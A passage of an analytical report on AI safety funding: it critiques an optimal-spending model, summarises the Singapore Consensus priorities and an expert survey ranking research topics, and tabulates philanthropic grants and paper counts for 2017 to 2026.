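| Change to the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
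|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the assumptions at random from wide ranges, such as zero to 2% for the risk. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a 65% chance that spending at least 1% of GDP is right.

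The best amount is zero when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Jones expresses this as a test. Spending nothing is best, roughly, if

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ (xi) is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and *T* is the number of years before the risk arrives. *W* is the most that people would pay to get rid of the removable risk entirely, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline the left side is

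0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

so spending is worthwhile. If money were only a fifth as effective, the left side would fall to 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. A risk of 0.1% instead of 1% would also make it zero.

### Ten years of benefits, one year of costs

The full model's figures are probably much too high, because the model appears to include the benefits of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. Jones estimates that removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk.

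The test for spending nothing has the same flaw. *T* is in the formula because ten years of spending does about ten times as much good as one year. But it also costs ten times as much, so *T* should cancel out. The left side is then

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

and the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. Most of the 10 million simulations would probably come out at zero too.

Even so, large spending isn't obviously wasteful. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and all ten years of costs included, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. If the risk stays at 1% but one future generation is also counted, it is between 2% and 3%. The simple formula's 1.8% is a share of one year's income, so spread over ten years it comes to 0.18% a year, or about $56 billion annually. Global spending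 on existential risk from AI was a little over $100 million in 2024, according to an estimate quoted in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

A break-even calculation is more useful than either version of the model. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. At $10 million a life, that is worth paying if it cuts the chance of extinction by at least

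$8,500 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.085 percentage points

for example from 1% to 0.915%. Nobody knows whether the money would achieve this. Jones assumes how effective spending is and has no data to estimate it from, since no country has ever spent a noticeable share of its GDP on AI safety. The model also treats the first billion dollars as barely more productive than the hundredth, although the first would presumably pay for the cheapest and most promising work. A funder deciding whether to give another $100 million needs to know what that sum would buy, and the model contains no evidence about it.

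### What the money would be for

Gilson puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That sum would cover anything that lowers the risk, not only research, so it would be a mistake to use it as a target for AI safety laboratories. DT Next points out that it would presumably pay for lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties as well as for scientists and computing power. Jones has suggested a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to fund safety research, but hasn't said how large the research budget should be.

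Neither proposal divides its money among ethics, controllability and alignment. Bengio and colleagues name all three kinds of work but don't say how much each should get. Jones counts only deaths from extinction, so research on biased hiring software has no value in the model unless it also makes extinction less likely. That makes the model a poor guide to ethics funding, since people care about fair treatment even when nobody's life is at stake.

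In principle, funders could use the formula to divide money between controllability and alignment. The best budget for each would be proportional to its η. If 1% more spending on controllability cut the risk by 0.02%, and 1% more on alignment cut it by 0.01%, controllability should get twice as much. But nobody has a credible estimate of η for AI safety as a whole, let alone for each part of it.

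### Are there enough researchers?

Even a much smaller increase would be limited by the shortage of people that Coefficient Giving already reports. If a researcher costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, $310 billion would fund 310,000 researchers for a year. The MATS training programme takes about 100 people at a time. A sudden increase in funding would mostly raise salaries or pay for weaker projects.

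The shortage limits how fast spending can grow more than how much it can eventually grow, because funders can pay to train people or to hire them from capability research. Guest and colleagues note that safety and capability work need much the same expertise, so moving a researcher from capability to safety would both help safety and slow capability. The one-third proposal therefore has an advantage over new grants, because a company that has to change its budget split can reassign its own staff.

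Some safety research is also short of computing power rather than staff. The AI Futures Project notes that certain lines of research and the monitoring of systems in use need large amounts of it. If AI systems can automate part of the research, as Resolution expects, computing power could replace some of the missing staff.

### Could safety research make AI more dangerous?

Safety research can speed up AI development. A safer model is easier to sell, and its developer can spend the profits on a more powerful one. Safety findings can also help capability research. Guest and colleagues cite capability researchers who said that work on interpretability had inspired a method for handling longer texts. Warnings about AI risk can have the same effect, since such worries were part of the reason OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were founded.

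The usual reply is that so many people already work on capability that a few accidental contributions from safety researchers hardly matter. This argument is convincing when the safety field is small, but less so if a third of all research money goes to safety. Funders can ask applicants to explain why a project would reduce risk more than it advances capability, and pay sceptics to look for flaws in it. They can also restrict who sees the most sensitive results, but then fewer people can check them.

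Gan's model suggests that it would be worth spending some money to find out how much safety work speeds up capability. A regulator who fixes the shares of computing in advance without knowing this could face a chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a regulator who knew. When safety work doesn't advance capability, not knowing how productive it is raises that chance by at most 0.15 points.

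Alignment can also help people with bad intentions. An AI system that faithfully serves its developer will refuse to help a customer build a weapon if the developer objects. But if the developer is a government that wants to spy on its opponents, better alignment makes the system more useful for spying. Better control has the same weakness, as is clear from AI Forge's definition of it.

Guest and colleagues reply that governments should keep the most powerful systems away from malicious users, for example by controlling access to large computing clusters and protecting models from theft. These measures work against criminals but not against a government that abuses its own systems. Stopping such a government takes courts, elections and laws on surveillance, so the objection is partly a reason to fund research on ethical impact alongside technical work.

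A more surprising danger is that research could make a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the public. Suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer $10 billion and benefit nobody else. An accident would cost the developer $100 billion and society as a whole $1 trillion. The table shows the expected losses, in billions of dollars, for three levels of risk.

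| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected loss | Society's expected loss | Will the developer release it? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 200 | No | No |
| 5% | 5 | 50 | Yes | No |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

Research that cuts the risk from 20% to 5% leaves society worse off, because the developer now releases a system it would otherwise have withheld. Further research would solve the problem, but so would a law making the developer pay for the full $1 trillion of damage, or a regulator with the power to block the release. Liability has limits, because a company worth $100 billion can't pay $1 trillion, and nobody can sue after an extinction.

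## Where the money went, compared with what experts ranked highest

Neither proposal for total spending specifies which research should come first. In 2025, participants at a conference in Singapore agreed on a list of priorities, and a think tank asked researchers to rate 105 topics.

### The Singapore Consensus

On April 26, 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss AI safety research. They included American and Chinese academics, staff of several governments' safety institutes, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out less than two weeks later.

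A committee of eight wrote the first draft, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and two researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, which 33 governments backed, and on earlier lists of priorities from companies, governments and academics. Participants then commented in several rounds, and the organisers tried to record points of broad agreement. It is much easier to agree that a topic matters than that it matters less than another, and the final document has no ranking. It sorts the research into three areas:

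- **Assessment** means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. It covers tests for dangerous abilities, better measurement, and ways for outsiders to audit a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** means specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does.
- **Control** means monitoring AI systems after release and stepping in when necessary. It also covers research on helping society adapt to AI.

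Most of this is technical controllability. Value alignment appears mainly in the part on development, where the document calls for systems that meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society". The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had pointed out to the American government that those three may want different things.

The 2015 priorities document, which Russell and Tegmark also helped to write, had separate headings for economics and for law and ethics. The Singapore document has neither, and it excludes policy research. It lists AI's effects on jobs, privacy and misinformation under assessment, as things to measure, and economic disruption under control, as something to adapt to. A researcher could use the list to justify a study of how many jobs an AI system eliminates, but not a study of who should decide whether to use the system. The participants did acknowledge that technical solutions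 are "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

They also identified research that rivals would benefit from sharing, such as risk thresholds and some verification methods. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety. Companies and countries therefore have a reason to share results, but each would still prefer that someone else pay for the research.

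### What the experts ranked highest

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical safety research into 105 topics and ranked them for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They invited 515 researchers to rate the topics, starting with those who had written important papers on each one, but only 53 responded. Among those who described their background, about half were academics and 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science.

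Respondents rated only the topics they knew. They used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) for two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. The table gives the top five topics and the bottom three.

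| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting what abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
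| 74 | Why networks with far more parameters than they seem to need still work | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Which solutions training methods tend to favour | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training reaches a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The respondents clearly preferred practical testing to the theory of machine learning. The exact order means much less, because so few people rated each topic. Three people rated the importance of the top topic, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 2, its score would have been

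4.25 × 4.25 = 18.06

and it would have dropped to joint eighth. The sixth-ranked topic, finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, has much better support: 16 people rated it and they largely agreed.

Many respondents had probably written leading papers on the topics they rated, which may have made their ratings generous, but nobody can check this because the survey was anonymous. Multiplying the scores is also a crude way to estimate value for money, since a topic rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as important as one rated 2.

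Averages can also hide promising ideas. Work on AI designs that people can verify ranked 45th, but its 12 raters disagreed more than the raters of any other topic. A funder who followed the average would ignore such work, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process would let one enthusiastic evaluator fund it.

The published list of the 15 most promising topics contains a small mistake. Every topic on it was supposed to average at least 4 on both questions, but two averaged less than 4 on tractability. Applying the rule correctly would replace them with the topics ranked 16th and 19th, the second of which is pluralistic value alignment (designing AI systems to respect the values of different groups).

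### The topics without a rank

The ranking covers only 76 topics, because O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 that had too few ratings, including all 20 on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They could not find enough people willing to rate those 20, even after contacting 45 more researchers in neglected categories, so the survey is not evidence that experts consider ethics unimportant.

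The questions would have put ethics at a disadvantage anyway. If biased hiring software cost 100,000 people $20,000 each in lost pay, the total would be $2 billion, well short of the $10 billion that counted as severe harm. The ranked topic closest to ethics was managing conflicts between different values, which came tenth based on ratings from four people.

### Field-wide spending, 2017 to 2026

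Estimates of total spending use such different methods that they can't be reliably compared from year to year. The figure of about $9 million for 2017 comes from a count of organisations trying to reduce existential risk from AI. For 2019, the careers charity 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million. For 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put worldwide spending on reducing AI risk at $10 million to $50 million. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80 million, according to estimates from their grant records.

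Spending may not have quadrupled between 2017 and 2019. Open Philanthropy alone awarded about $43 million for technical safety in 2017, including $30 million to OpenAI to be spent over several years. Measured by awards instead of spending, the field's funding in 2017 was at least as high as the 2019 estimate.

The best recent figures are from Manifund. The table gives them in millions of dollars.

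| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Estimates and double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own count for 2025 is 351 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2026 is a guess |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Mostly advises other donors; 2026 target comes from a deleted page |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 2026 is a maximum for all its causes, including animal welfare |
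| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | Fundraising goal |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Includes some causes other than AI |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | First round only; includes about 2 from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Both are estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2026 is a guess |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Partly Coefficient's money |
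| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 | Estimated from a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Includes grants by the Tactical Opportunities Fund |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Formerly the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Three corrections bring the 2025 total down to about $500 million. The largest uses Coefficient's own count. The second counts only the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI grants, which *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts at about $29 million as a best guess. The third removes $1.75 million that the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund. A stricter definition of safety reduces the total much more. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future donations, describes $326 million as about 1.5 times the field's 2025 funding, which implies a total of about $217 million.

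None of these totals includes government spending, most company spending, or money from the public-interest foundations. They are small compared with climate philanthropy, which Coefficient Giving puts at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, or 18 to 30 times the corrected figure. Coefficient uses this comparison to argue that AI safety is underfunded. The comparison is fair about scale, but it doesn't show what more money would achieve.

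The 2026 column is mostly a forecast. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI that year. By November, outsiders could trace at least $527 million of this by adding three large grants to those in its public lists. The Next Web (2026) reported that Coefficient would give about $2 billion to all causes in 2026, roughly half of it to global health charities recommended by GiveWell. After the AI commitments, that would leave nothing for biosecurity or farm animals, so either the $2 billion figure is out of date or it counts different things from the AI figure.

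Forecasts can also fail completely when a funder collapses. The FTX Future Fund gave somewhere between $19 million and $32 million to AI safety in 2022 before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt that November. Some recipients had to return their grants.

### Splitting the total

Published grants reveal the purpose of only about a third of the money. The table divides the corrected 2025 total, in millions of dollars.

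| Part of the total | Amount | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | 157 | Controllability 97–135, value alignment 22–60 |
| Coefficient Giving, security and field-building | 194 | No published split |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | Technical research, no published split |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI grants | 29 | Perhaps up to 15 for ethical impact |
| Other funders | 110 | No published split |
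| Total | 500 | |

The ranges in the first row assume that Coefficient spent equally on each of the 21 areas in its 2025 call. Thirteen were about controllability, three were about alignment, and five could go either way. Controllability's minimum is therefore

13 ÷ 21 × $157 million = $97 million

The true figure could be outside the range, because Coefficient favoured some areas and also made grants outside the call. The $15 million for ethical impact is the amount the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for applicants that mentioned freedom or fairness, and some of those applicants do technical work.

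Most ethics funding comes from foundations that aren't in either table. Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year would add about 5% to the expected total for 2026, though much of that money is for advocacy and journalism. Alignment's share may rise sharply in 2026, because Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution is more than twice the upper estimate for alignment in the table.

Manifund's database, Trace, may eventually allow a better breakdown of the funding. It covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by November. But Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some funders' totals are guesses. Trace lists individual grants for only 9% of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated $47 million.

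### Safety's share of AI research

Published papers are easier to sort than grants. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimates that safety accounted for about 2% of AI research from 2018 to 2023. It defines safety very broadly. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the main subjects, so the 2% includes a good deal of ethics. That was deliberate, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

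*How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a narrower definition of safety, centred on advanced AI and misaligned goals, and puts ethics and fairness in a separate category. A language model classified 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety's share of the papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

The narrower definition can give the larger share because the conferences are a small and unusual part of AI research, and their safety share grew especially fast after 2023, when ETO's count ends. Both figures are weak evidence about budgets.

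Classified by the rule used for the 2015 grants, about 68% of the 2,328 safety papers at these conferences concern controllability and 20% concern value alignment. The rest are mixed or general. In Coefficient's 2025 call, 62% of the areas concerned controllability and 14% concerned alignment, so researchers and the largest funder have similar priorities at the level of these broad categories.

However, the 13 funders in the table can't account for all of this research. None of them is Chinese, but ETO's *AI safety* reports that the number of articles with Chinese authors grew 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for articles with American authors.

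### Rankings, papers and grants

The match with the experts' rankings is weaker for individual topics. For each topic, the table gives the experts' ranking, the number of conference papers and an example of funding.

| Topic | Rank out of 76 | Papers out of 2,328 | Example of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities | 1st | No separate count | $68 million for Epoch AI |
| Testing for dangerous abilities and scheming | 2nd, 3rd and 5th | 89 | C$50 million for Canada's safety institute |
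| Safety of interacting AI systems | 7th, 8th and 11th | 45 | Up to $10 million from Schmidt Sciences and partners |
| AI control | 15th | 9 | More than $70 million for Redwood Research |
| Interpretability | 13th to 60th | 657 | A third of the areas in Coefficient's 2025 call |
| Debate and similar methods of oversight | 32nd to 63rd | 164 | $160 million for Resolution, which works on alignment theory |
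| Mathematical proofs about AI systems | 54th | No separate count | £59 million for ARIA's programme |

Funders have supported most of the research areas that experts ranked highest, but few conference papers cover them, partly because safety institutes and companies often publish test results as reports instead. Interpretability, by contrast, accounts for 28% of the papers but received mixed ratings. Experts ranked checking whether interpretability methods work 13th, but mapping the individual features and circuits inside models only 60th.

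High-ranked topics can have drawbacks too. One respondent worried that research on predicting AI's abilities would also help developers to increase them.

The two most striking mismatches are Resolution and ARIA, which received large sums for work that experts ranked fairly low. The low rankings don't make the grants mistakes, because the survey asked what $10 million could achieve in two years, and Resolution's grant is 16 times larger. O'Brien and colleagues also listed nine topics that experts considered important but hard to advance on that budget. Most concern computer security, but two are methods from alignment theory. Resolution thinks theory is now tractable mainly because AI systems have become so useful for mathematical research, and the survey closed in March 2025, before that happened.

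### Does money lead or follow?

A 2026 dataset offers some evidence on whether funders start new lines of research or join existing ones. It covers 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, including grants, publications and the founding of organisations. Its compiler concluded that money and research attention rarely arrive together.

The compiler estimated how many papers each topic's grants would be expected to produce by multiplying them by the field's average number of papers per dollar. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its roughly $1 million in grants, which suggests that funding lagged far behind research. Governance seemed to show the opposite, with funding rising ahead of publications, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

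The interpretability result is unreliable because the dataset undercounts funding for the topic. Open Philanthropy gave the research group EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability in November 2023, more than the dataset's total for the whole topic. The dataset also has no grants for evaluations before 2024, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $325,000 in 2023 to the team that became METR. It contains only 79 itemised grants, compared with more than 4,900 in Trace. The governance result is also doubtful, because policy researchers often write briefings, which a count of scientific preprints will miss.

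AI control is a more convincing example of funding coming before the research. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021, the year Redwood started, and Redwood had set out its research agenda on control by 2023. But the grant went to Redwood because it was a promising group, and AI control barely existed as a field, so a funder that paid only for established topics would have missed the opportunity.

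The number of preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as companies made RLHF a standard way to train their products. By then, RLHF research no longer depended on safety grants.

Across the whole field, Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants fell from about $82 million in 2021 to no more than about $50 million in 2024, while the number of safety preprints rose from 351 to 2,191. The dataset isn't enough to determine whether funding contributed to this growth, because grants may take years to affect the number of papers. For example, a grant made in 2021 might train a student who publishes in 2024.

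The conference papers suggest that most of the recent growth in safety research came from outside the usual safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the study tracked. In 2026, only 150 of 954 (about 16%) did. The count misses some links, but probably too few to change this conclusion. Researchers may have turned to safety because language models had become important to everyone in the field.

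### What the grants produced

Funders have published much more about what they gave than about what their grants achieved. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2017, it counted papers and workshops and tried to judge which projects would have gone ahead anyway. A newer measure of output is the number of safety papers at conferences that acknowledge each funder. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in eight. This measure favours funders of academic research and, like the 2017 counts, doesn't measure safety.

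Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reviews the platform's early grants, including $143,000 that four people gave Timaeus in August 2023. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund argues that because its giving is hits-based, a few successes like this are enough to justify regranting.

Coefficient's grant is weak evidence that the early money did good, for the same reasons that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's later support for Timaeus is weak evidence. Coefficient presumably also made the grant in large part because of Geoffrey Irving's reputation.

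Applicants who narrowly missed out would make a better comparison. Britain's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and funded 60, so its reviewers must have rejected some that were almost as good as the weakest winners. If both groups publish equally useful work over the next three years, the grants probably changed little. Somebody would have to judge the work without knowing who had won. They could draw on the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, which asked respondents what signs of progress to look for in each topic.
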